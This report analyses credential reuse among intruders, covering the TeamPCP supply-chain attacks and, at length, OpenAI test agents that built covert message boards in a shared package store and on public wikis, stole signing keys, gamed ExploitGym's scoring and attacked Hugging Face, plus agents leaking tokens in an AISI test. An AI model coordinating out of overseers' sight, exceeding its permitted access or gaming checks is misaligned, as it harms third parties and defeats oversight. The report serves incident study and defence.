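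There is less doubt about TeamPCP's part in the March attack. The malware contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security warned that the label could be a false flag but thought the group's involvement plausible because the code and targets resembled its earlier work. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police in Perth charged two alleged members on 26 August.

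Nobody has publicly shown whether hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP are the same or separate. Malware Patrol's *Threat Actor Profile* (2026) lists hackerbot-claw among the kinds of AI tools TeamPCP used, but Aqua's comparison of the logs makes that less likely. A TeamPCP member told *Forbes* that the group had used an AI agent to trick Aqua's service account into giving it access to GitHub. The member gave no details and, according to Sophos, did not mention hackerbot-claw. In Yalon's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, a member called "T", speaking only for himself, said that AI helped write the malware but that a human did all the research into how the targeted tools worked. Both members had reason to exaggerate their skills.

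The operator of hackerbot-claw might also have known some members of TeamPCP without taking part in the March attack. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that TeamPCP is "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a crew with a single operator.

It is also unclear how much hackerbot-claw did on its own. BoostSecurity believes that its operator used OpenClaw, the program behind many of Moltbook's agents. The campaign lasted about 37 hours and used a different technique against each project. An AI agent could have done this, but so could a person with an AI assistant. The account's description of itself is not evidence that nobody was choosing its targets or approving its actions, so it does not establish that hackerbot-claw was a rogue agent.

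### What the possible answers imply

TeamPCP could have obtained its access to Trivy in several ways, and they have different implications for facilitation.

| If this is what happened | Did one intruder help another? |
|---|---|
| One operator ran all the accounts | No. The same intruder came back |
| MegaGame10418 worked with TeamPCP, and hackerbot-claw was a stranger using the same weakness | No. The weakness was a common exposure |
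| Whoever stole the credentials sold them to TeamPCP | Yes, through the market |
| TeamPCP found credentials that an unrelated intruder had left within reach | Yes, incidentally |

The published evidence best fits a stranger using the same weakness, because Aqua's logs distinguish hackerbot-claw from the other activity. It is less certain that MegaGame10418 worked with TeamPCP. Aqua Security describes the February and March intruders as one attacker, and the same token appears in both the early March activity and the later attack, but neither Aqua's description nor the token shows who committed the original theft. Microsoft (2026) was more careful, writing that the attackers used access from an earlier incident without saying they caused that incident.

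If hackerbot-claw was an unrelated AI agent, its break-in may have made things harder for TeamPCP. The deletion of Trivy's releases prompted a clean-up that could have shut out every intruder at once. An intruder trying to steal unnoticed would have had little reason to delete them, but the logs that researchers have made public do not show whether hackerbot-claw did.

MegaGame10418 could have helped other attackers by accident. Its script sent the stolen credentials, encoded but not encrypted, to a temporary online inbox whose address was written in the script. BoostSecurity recovered the script and used the address to look up when the inbox had last received something. A stranger who found the script in time might have been able to read the credentials, though there is no sign that anyone did. An AI agent that stole credentials this carelessly could help another without either knowing.

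TeamPCP's March malware was harder for strangers to exploit. If it could not reach the group's server, it created a public project on the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there. Anyone could find these projects by their distinctive name, but only TeamPCP had the key to decrypt the data.

### From theft to ransomware

In late March, TeamPCP announced a partnership with Vect, a group that rents out ransomware. Sophos says the partnership allowed Vect to attack any organisation compromised through Trivy or LiteLLM, and reports at least one confirmed Vect attack using credentials from TeamPCP. Vect needed TeamPCP's agreement but did not have to break into that victim's network itself. This was market-mediated facilitation, much like the partnerships between access brokers and ransomware crews.

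TeamPCP's partnership with Vect shows how a poor partner can undermine an exchange. Researchers found that Vect's program permanently destroyed any file larger than 128 kilobytes instead of encrypting it, so a victim who paid might recover almost nothing. TeamPCP responded that it had never used Vect's program, only its own, called CipherForce. "T" told Yalon that the group lost much of its interest in encrypting files after "the Vect debacle".

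"T" also said that the group works with others because connections let it sell information quickly, and that it gives priority to large organisations and to credentials that are about to expire. Its partner LAPSUS$ is an extortion group that "T" called very reliable. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, LAPSUS$ tried and failed to sell data that it said came from the drug company AstraZeneca, then gave the data away, so strangers could use it.

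In May, the source code of a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages, appeared online. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used it to compromise the most widely downloaded packages. The security company Dataminr, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, found that the group planned to buy any valuable access that contestants gained. A stranger could therefore use the worm without dealing with TeamPCP, then sell the group the resulting access.

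An agent with no owner could in principle do both, since the code was free and the payment was in cryptocurrency. It would still have to trust TeamPCP to pay, and it might have had nowhere neutral to complain, because TeamPCP announced that same month that it had become a co-owner of BreachForums, a criminal marketplace, responsible for resolving disputes (MITRE ATT&CK, 2026).

### The credentials that still worked in August

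In August 2026, two security companies reported on an archive of data from the March attacks. CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 automated pipelines. Hudson Rock counted 433,909 files totalling 153 gigabytes and matched 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains. The totals are so close that the companies were probably counting the same files. Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, notes CloudSEK's warning that an organisation's appearance in the data does not prove that anyone stole its credentials. Cardiet's employer, Vectra AI, also appears in the data.

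Most of the archive seems to come from Trivy. The security company SOCRadar examined the dates on 2,188 organisations' records and found that 95% showed data being collected before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. Companies that searched their logs only for 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, could easily have missed the theft.

Cardiet also recounts a rare test of whether victims had cleaned up. One organisation in the archive told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced all its credentials. Beaumont checked that the organisation's policy allowed outsiders to test them, and found that they still worked nearly five months after the thefts. This was a single test of an unnamed organisation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. TeamPCP had found the same weakness at Checkmarx, where it defaced a project on 9 May, seven weeks after its first attack,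 with a message mocking the company for again failing to replace its credentials.

Stolen credentials that still work after the clean-up can help people who had no part in the theft. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign for sale. Beaumont said that "terabytes of creds" were circulating online, which would let strangers use them without paying. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal said that the archive was not circulating widely, so it is unclear how many people could get a free copy.

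Some owners may never learn that their credentials are in the archive. Hudson Rock found many files that contained secrets but nothing to identify the organisations they came from, so nobody can warn those organisations. The credentials will keep working for anyone who obtains a copy until they expire or their owners happen to replace them.

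## How isolated OpenAI agents found one another in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are easier to study than the Trivy intruders because OpenAI kept logs of their actions and reasoning. Investigators of the Trivy breaches could not see the intruders' reasoning, so they had to infer from tools and tokens whether one intruder had helped another. OpenAI's logs show how agents it meant to isolate progressed from stray files and notes to a joint attack.

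Two accounts came out on 26 August. One was an OpenAI technical report on events from April to July. The other was a study of the agents' transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, by Wijk and colleagues (two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation).

### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments with little or no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that ran on a product called Artifactory. Agents in different sandboxes shared this store and a single login, which let them add files as well as download packages.

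On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents it could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the store, failed, and left a file there as a by-product. The file was not meant for anyone, and OpenAI does not report that anyone used it. It may not have been the first, since OpenAI also lists a file that agents wrote to the store on 20 April but does not explain its purpose.

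On 12 May, an agent in another training run could not get a protein database file it needed. It guessed that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It did not know whether another agent would look there.

From 13 May, agents probing the store for their own purposes found notes like this one and added their own requests and information. Training gives many agents similar tasks, so one agent's request was likely to interest others, and on the same day a separate agent in the same experiment was looking for the same file. OpenAI doesn't say when an agent first answered a note, but the earliest two-way exchange on its list of events is from 17 June, on a second installation of the store.

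By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly because of information from the notes, so one agent's activity was clearly making another's easier.

OpenAI's first public account gave a different impression of how the agents met. Executives told the Black Hat security conference in August that the model had created several copies of itself, which then began to work together (Fortune, 2026). Copies that one agent launches for a joint task would have been coordinated from the start. The later technical report describes agents in separate environments. That fits the note of 12 May better, because the note's author had to guess that other agents might be there.

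OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. One team noticed an agent using the notes in late May. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. By then agents had gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI took it offline the next day and switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. OpenAI concedes that the leaders handling incidents had not yet understood how significant the messages were.

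### Traces as signals

Biologists use "stigmergy" to mean coordination through changes to a shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term in 1959 to explain how termites build. One termite drops a pellet of soil, the pellet prompts another to add its own, and a structure rises although no termite has a plan or gives instructions.

An agent can learn from even a useless file in a software store that other agents are around and where they leave things. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found cases of agents writing notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test what the system allowed. Other agents that came across these notes sometimes inferred that they were not alone and could use the same system to collaborate.

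Ordinary downloads gave the same clue, because the store kept copies of the packages that its users had fetched.

Termites respond to a pellet in a fairly fixed way, while an agent built on a language model can work out why somebody left a note, answer it, suggest something else to do, and write the next note for a particular reader. Agents can therefore go from leaving traces to holding a conversation much more easily than insects can.

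### The new boards of July

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed testing and began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to capture a "flag", a string of text that proves it got in. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new work, but the permissions agents needed to install packages still let them create folders in the rebuilt store.

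By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, some agents were exchanging messages through the new store. About five hours after that first board became active, another agent started a second one without knowing about the first. This agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had found that it could create folders and had spent about seven hours looking for a way to use them. It concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that many other agents used the store, so it wrote a request for ideas into the name of a new folder.

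The request was so terse that a person would have struggled to understand it. Other agents seemed to understand such messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. The founder did not fully realise what it had started, and apparently believed the others had all discovered messaging at the same time.

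| Time since the founder's first message | Agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188, not counting files |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953, not counting files |
| End of 13 July | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

In the first wave, 53 agents posted in the first three hours and 23 more in the next three. The number of new posters rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The agents could recruit only those that OpenAI had started, so their growth does not show how fast rogue agents could spread. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of the agents used the board.

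The founder did not know about the earlier board, but agents invented this way of communicating twice independently only in a limited sense. The July agents that built the boards came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old message board was in use. Wiping the store deleted the notes but not any habits the model had picked up in training. A shared training history can therefore lead two agents to the same idea even if they have never been in contact.

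### What the agents pooled

Within an hour of the founder's first message, an agent posted a theory of how ExploitGym generated its flags, and another agent later confirmed it. Any agent could now work out the flag for its own task without breaking into anything. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second model would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them worked for days on joint projects to get past that check, although OpenAI had not set it up and they could have passed by submitting the flags.

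They also shared access to the outside world. Early on 9 July, an agent posted a key and instructions for breaking into a server that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. About five hours later, agents were running commands on it. They could already reach the internet, but the server was more convenient, and they later used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's own platform was not affected.

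The attack began on the morning of 9 July, when the founder found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful and asked whether any other agent had a login. A day later, an agent called 38148c, which had gone looking in response to that request, found exposed credentials and posted them to the board. Wijk and colleagues say that it found two that worked, and OpenAI says 14.

On 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server. Before that, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established there soon joined in, and about 700 took part in total. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

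Some agents benefited without breaking in themselves. One running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released to the public, took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset. Another never accessed the compromised servers but read stolen material that others had uploaded to a public page. Both cases resemble incidental facilitation, although they happened during a coordinated attack.

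Messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. About ten hours after founding the board, PHASEONE10841 met a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on a file of its findings so that the new agent could continue the work. Wijk and colleagues call the new agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

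As the board filled up, agents needed ways to organise it. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder to serve as its personal mailbox, but no agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and others then copied the arrangement. The agents also adopted signals for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, with mixed results. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

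As in anonymous criminal markets, the agents could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check whether they came from the same author. By the end of that day, nineteen agents had published the keys needed for these checks and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

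Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some experiments needed one agent to fail its task while others watched, which a single agent cannot do. But the investigators say they cannot tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general way to pass ExploitGym that most of them were looking for.

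### Why the agents cooperated

In the toy model of a stolen key, an agent that finds something valuable does better by keeping it secret, but agents on the board shared their findings freely. Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any explicit trades and did not notice agents taking from the group while refusing to contribute. Several features of the tests help explain this.

Many agents were stuck. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken with the intended flaw, which is more than the share that nobody solved. One possible reason is that models passed some of those tasks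 in other ways, since OpenAI did not check which method they used.

Agents with impossible tasks also wanted the same thing. A trick for passing ExploitGym would have helped all of them, and one agent could use it without leaving less for the others. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to the scorer, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' logs, 25 as following an assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. Agents could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, but the figures suggest that self-interest and generosity mostly led agents to do the same things.

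When helping the others could hurt an agent's own task, the agents chose differently. Some that had little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the others something. Recruiters looked for such volunteers and sometimes pressed them hard to keep their promises. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too great. Another made the same calculation as in the toy model and considered holding back a method until it had used it, in case a rush of other agents led the owner to close the opening.

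Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the board. OpenAI gave agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its customers get, and let many run for days. A larger budget gives an agent more time to explore the store after its first ideas fail. It also makes asking for help more worthwhile, because the agent will still be running when an answer arrives.

Agents could form the first message board in May because they shared a login, which let them write notes that others could read without exploiting a software flaw. The login does not explain the July boards, because agents built those after OpenAI had withdrawn it from new work. The agents still shared the store itself, which OpenAI had not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

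Finally, training had probably taught the agents to look for partners. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among helpers and exchange information through an official tool. It found that, in rare cases, agents in training also learned to use improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and that training reinforced this. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing on data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

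OpenAI believes that the habit spread from the official tool to other settings. That is plausible, but neither account includes an experiment that separates the effect of training from the effects of impossible tasks or long budgets. A model without this training might also have turned to other agents if it had been stuck for days with no other options.

The agents generally understood they were going beyond their instructions. One decided to stay out of the attack because it was malicious. Far more often, agents noted the problem and carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. Some agents instead treated the message board as the authority to consult.

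### The same behaviour on public websites

While some agents were leaving notes in OpenAI's store, others were leaving messages on the open internet. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, who found that agents with web research tasks had turned a dormant German wiki for software developers into a message board. The tasks appear to have had a time limit, and agents left answers for one another so that they could finish sooner.

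Agents made test edits on a wiki page on 11 May and began posting lists of links on the German site on 24 May. A human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they saved copies under names beginning with ZZZ. Apart from a short burst at the start of July, activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

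Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls the wiki the true first message board. Whether it was first depends on what counts as a message board, because the wiki's test edits came a day before the first note in OpenAI's store, but its lists of links came 12 days after that note. He also thinks the wiki explains why agents in July began their messages with "zz". Wijk and colleagues offer another explanation, that the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. They add that the founder may have borrowed the prefix from a folder it had seen called "zzhacked". The habit could have passed from the wiki to the store through training, but agents had a practical reason to adopt it in both places.

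Nobody has established how so many agents arrived at the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned the wiki's address during training, so later agents could go straight to it. If so, agents could find one another without seeing any trace of each other, because they had the same training.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers later found more sites. According to Fortune (2026), agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites, some of them about an Iowa cancer statistics task. A public page of web statistics at Vanderbilt University showed one user's access key for a crime database, left there by agents' requests.

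That key is much more like the freight company's forgotten token than like anything in OpenAI's store. An agent run by a stranger could have picked it up without knowing where it came from or joining any board, though there is no report that one did. The wiki agents had ordinary research tasks, so time pressure and a shared place to write were apparently enough to produce this behaviour, without hacking tests or a private software store.

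### What the investigators could not see

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read all of this themselves, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often sided with the agents they were analysing. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the coordination among those agents look more impressive than it was. They did not notice the model deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out.

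The investigators' data was fairly complete for the main board. They tested it by taking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the source of each. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. Earlier versions of their analysis were less well supported, because the roughly 285 transcripts that OpenAI first supplied contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators persisted and OpenAI invited them back twice, which made a large difference to the result.

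There is less independent evidence about how the contact began. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the evidence for the stray file and the first notes in May comes only from OpenAI's own account. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had shut away after the incident, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the investigators' report, but they say that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their wording.

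### How far the case reaches

All of these agents came from OpenAI. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also searched for transcripts of all agents that had used the board and found 1,196, of which 122 (10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' behavior is a poor test of whether unrelated agents would cooperate, because two models from one company may have learned the same habits.

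OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, including instructions to stay within bounds and filters that block dangerous hacking requests. It later found that testing models with the usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency to break into systems they weren't supposed to access by a factor of more than 100. A criminal or a rogue agent would have no reason to restore such safeguards, so this finding is more relevant to OpenAI's customers than to agents outside anyone's control.

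The agents also avoided most of the difficulties a rogue agent would face. OpenAI paid for their computing, ran them side by side and gave them shared storage. Rogue agents on the open internet would have to keep themselves running and would be scattered across millions of machines, with little reason to look in the same place at the same time.

Even so, the case shows that unplanned help and coordination can be stages of one process. The agents moved from one stage to the next as each agent found a little more than it had expected, and each stage required different things of them.

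| Stage | Example | What the second agent needed | How much similar agents help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace with no intended reader | The stray file of 8 May | Access to the store and a reason to look around | Little |
| A signal to an unknown reader | The note of 12 May | To understand the request and have something to offer | Some, because similar agents have similar needs |
| An exchange | Two-way messages by 17 June | To return to the same place while the other was still running | Some |
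| Joint work | Assignments from 9 July | Willingness to spend its own time on the group's aims | Probably a great deal |

An agent from another developer could probably manage the first two stages, because it would only have to find a file and understand it. It might also reply if it were stuck and had time. Wijk and colleagues note reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but those reports do not show agents from rival companies sharing a board. Joint work is much less certain, because it relied on a shared goal and a readiness to trust strangers that may have come from shared training.

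"Uncoordinated" therefore describes agents at a particular moment. Two agents that have never been in contact may start working together after one reads the other's notes, and agents that are working together can also become uncoordinated again. Most of the agents on the board stopped suddenly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Their messages and files stayed in the store, where agents from a different OpenAI model found some of their signing keys a week later.

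## The keys a second OpenAI model found

The recorded incident most like the freight company's forgotten token happened in OpenAI's own package store. On 13 July 2026, agents stole the key that the store used to sign its login tokens. Six days later, in a separate test run, agents running on a different OpenAI model found the key and made themselves administrators. This key was unrelated to the ones that some agents used to sign their messages.

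### From theft to reuse

The first group of agents took almost four and a half days to get the signing key. When OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, it closed the flaw that had given agents administrator control in June. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were examining the new store's token service by late on 8 July, and they tried and failed to become administrators the next day. By early on 13 July, agents had prepared a doctored software package that would make the store run their code, and they waited for a signal from other agents before publishing it. They used it to read the signing key at 08:46 UTC.

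OpenAI did not notice the theft, and its tests continued. On 19 July, agents running on the second model searched parts of the store's cache that were readable without logging in. They found the encrypted signing key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. They decrypted the key and forged an administrator's token, which the store accepted.

The files were still there because OpenAI had no reason to delete them. Any agent that could install packages could read them, and they included the forging code, so the finders didn't have to work out how the store's tokens were built. The key still worked because nobody had replaced it. The finders could undo the encryption because the same cache held what they needed to do so, whereas TeamPCP had kept the key to its encrypted uploads private.

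The accounts and plug-ins that the June intruders left behind did not last as long. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts in the old store, and later added plug-ins that ran their commands. OpenAI took that store offline on 5 July, so any agent that arrived later had to start again. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes that OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests before it had connected the agents' messages with their repeated attempts to break out.

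### Why a copied signing key keeps working

A login token of this kind is a short text that identifies the holder and lists what they may do, followed by a signature. The server accepts the text if the signature is valid. The forged tokens of 13 July used a scheme called RS256, which uses a private number to sign and a public number to check the signature.

A toy version with tiny numbers shows the principle. Suppose the private number is 7, the public number is 3, and both sides work with remainders after dividing by 33. The store first turns the token's text into a number, say 5, and signs it by raising 5 to the power 7:

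5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14

To check the signature, the store raises 14 to the power 3:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5

The result matches the number for the text, so the signature is valid. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has a practical way to work out the private number from the public one. But anyone who has copied the private number will produce the same 14 as the store, so nobody can tell from the signature who made it.

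An intruder with the key therefore doesn't need to keep a hidden program running. OpenAI notes that the 19 July agents had no need to, because they could make new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. The usual ways of removing an intruder also don't work against a copied key.

| What the defender does | Hidden program on the server | Extra administrator account | Copied signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
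| Deletes the program | Gone | Still works | Still works |
| Deletes the account | Still works | Gone | Still works |
| Cancels one forged token | Still works | Still works | Holder signs another |
| Replaces the signing key | Still works | Still works | Useless |

Trivy's maintainers had many credentials to replace and missed some. If OpenAI had known about the theft, it could have disabled every copy of this key at once by replacing the key.

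Using the key can also alert defenders to it. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity connected with the store's roles, and by 17:37 staff were stopping the tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether the forged token set off the alert. If it did, the second group's use of the key made it useless to any later finder.

### Were the two groups in contact?

OpenAI describes the second group as using material left by earlier activity, which would make this incidental facilitation. However, the message board where agents had shared credentials and tools was still there on 19 July. The second group may have followed a message to the key, or the thieves may have left the files for any agent that needed them, which would make the files a signal.

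The published evidence does not settle this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report contains no code and none of the agents' actual messages, so readers cannot tell whether the files came with instructions. The transcripts might show how the second group found them, but Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to 13 July. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the reuse.

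The two models also had a good deal in common. The second came from the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI does not explain how closely the second model was related to the research model behind the July board. It traced the 19 July alert to an ExploitGym run, so at least some agents that day had the same kind of hacking task as the earlier ones. Agents with similar training and tasks, using the same store, were likely to look in the same places.

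OpenAI reports no exchange between the two groups. Most likely, the help went one way, between agents that had never dealt with each other, and their shared environment gave the second model a far better chance of finding the keys than it would have had on the open internet.

It is less clear whether the second group needed the help. OpenAI did not block the doctored-package method until 20 July, so these agents could in principle have stolen the key themselves. On 19 July, agents in another run also broke out of one of the store's containers (isolated software environments) through a recently published Linux flaw. The leftover key may have saved the second group days of work, which would count as facilitation. The key adds to *r* only if the group would have failed without it.

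That day, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's cloud machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring software. OpenAI describes the two runs together, so it is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the reused key.

### An altered image that nobody loaded

From 9 July, agents also planted a container image in the store, though it apparently helped nobody. Test systems start their containers from these images, which are packaged copies of software. An agent found a flaw that made the store misread a specially written request. The store then fetched an image from an outside account the agents were using and saved it under the name of a trusted image for one of OpenAI's hacking tests.

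The agent was trying to get its own target, the machine it had to break into, to start from the altered image, so that it could run any command there and complete its task. But the target was already running, and would load the image only if OpenAI's systems restarted or replaced it. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents volunteered to crash their own targets to try to force this. The researchers never saw the store supply an altered target, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload loaded the image.

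Like the key, the altered image was in the shared store and could have helped a later agent. That agent would not have had to find the image, because the test system would have loaded it automatically. An agent given the same target might then have had a much easier task, if it could work out how to use the planted opening. But the image was useless until a test system requested that particular file, whereas the key was useful to any agent that found it.

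### What the responders removed

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut down six groups of containers.

Agents had failed to gain administrator control of the rebuilt store before 13 July. If all 22 accounts were on the rebuilt store, the agents had created them in about a week. Each account would have given the agent that made it another way back in. But another agent could use an account only if it could also get the password or token, and OpenAI does not say how many accounts this was true of. The 311 repositories show how widely the agents had been writing, but they don't show how much of that material others could use. The main board alone had about 1.2 million entries in the copy that Wijk and colleagues received, so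 a later agent would have had plenty to search through.

The agents had kept credentials and attack files in a stranger's account on another company's storage service, and OpenAI found that they had copied a signing key for the store to an external site. An outsider with the key would still have needed to reach the store, an internal service. On 19 July, agents set up public connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's research systems to the internet. OpenAI does not say whether that part included the store, and it reports no outsider using the key.

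### A token that passed between developers

All the agents in the store belonged to OpenAI. Less than a week after the clean-up, an agent from one developer used a credential that another developer's agent had published. This happened during a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to break into a simulated network, with internet access so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of these attempts, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

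Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that a Mythos 5 agent put an access token for its GitHub account on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and began using a shared project as a message board. Sol later found the token too, and OpenAI (2026) confirms that Sol used it to check whether a machine in the simulated network was fetching updates from GitHub or a similar service.

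iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the Mythos 5 agent leaked the credentials on purpose, so that other agents taking the same test could use them. AISI adds that an agent left public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. The token was therefore a message to unknown readers, like the note asking for a missing file in OpenAI's store. One of those readers was a model from a different developer, so agents don't need to be trained by the same company to find such a message and act on it.

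However, the agents shared a test, with the same kind of target and many of the same clues, so they had reason to search for the same things. Chaos Labs describes a Mythos 5 agent searching GitHub for names connected with its fictional target. Two unrelated rogue agents would rarely search for the same name. AISI judged actions out of scope in only one of Sol's 35 runs, but that is a poor guide to how often agents would find such a token, because some runs may have ended before the token appeared.

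Sol gained little. It registered accounts with outside internet services and used one to put a server holding attack files online, but the set-up did not work. GitHub accounts are also free, but a ready-made account can save an agent without a legal identity a lot of trouble. In an earlier incident that Anthropic (2026) investigated, a Mythos 5 agent was trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, but neither worked. It then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

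### Why other developers' reports may miss such cases

The PyPI case is one of four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, which its first scan had missed, in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The four incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic found that each Claude agent had worked alone and had not tried to coordinate with others.

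In one incident, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name resembled that of the fictional target. This is common exposure, since the name would have led each run there on its own. Similarly, at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of an invented one. Irregular said other developers' models had been involved in related incidents in the same test environment. Models from two companies may therefore have attacked the same site, though neither company names its victim. If they did, the second could have benefited from changes the first had made.

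Meta and Google have also reported break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* mentions that Meta announced its models had hacked real systems during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Neither incident is known to have involved anything another developer's agent left behind.

That is only weak evidence that such reuse is rare. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But an agent that picked up a stray password and did little with it could easily fall below that level of severity. Anthropic's transcripts would also show where its agent had found the password, but not necessarily who had left it there. If the earlier intruder belonged to another company, that company would have the record of the password being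 left.

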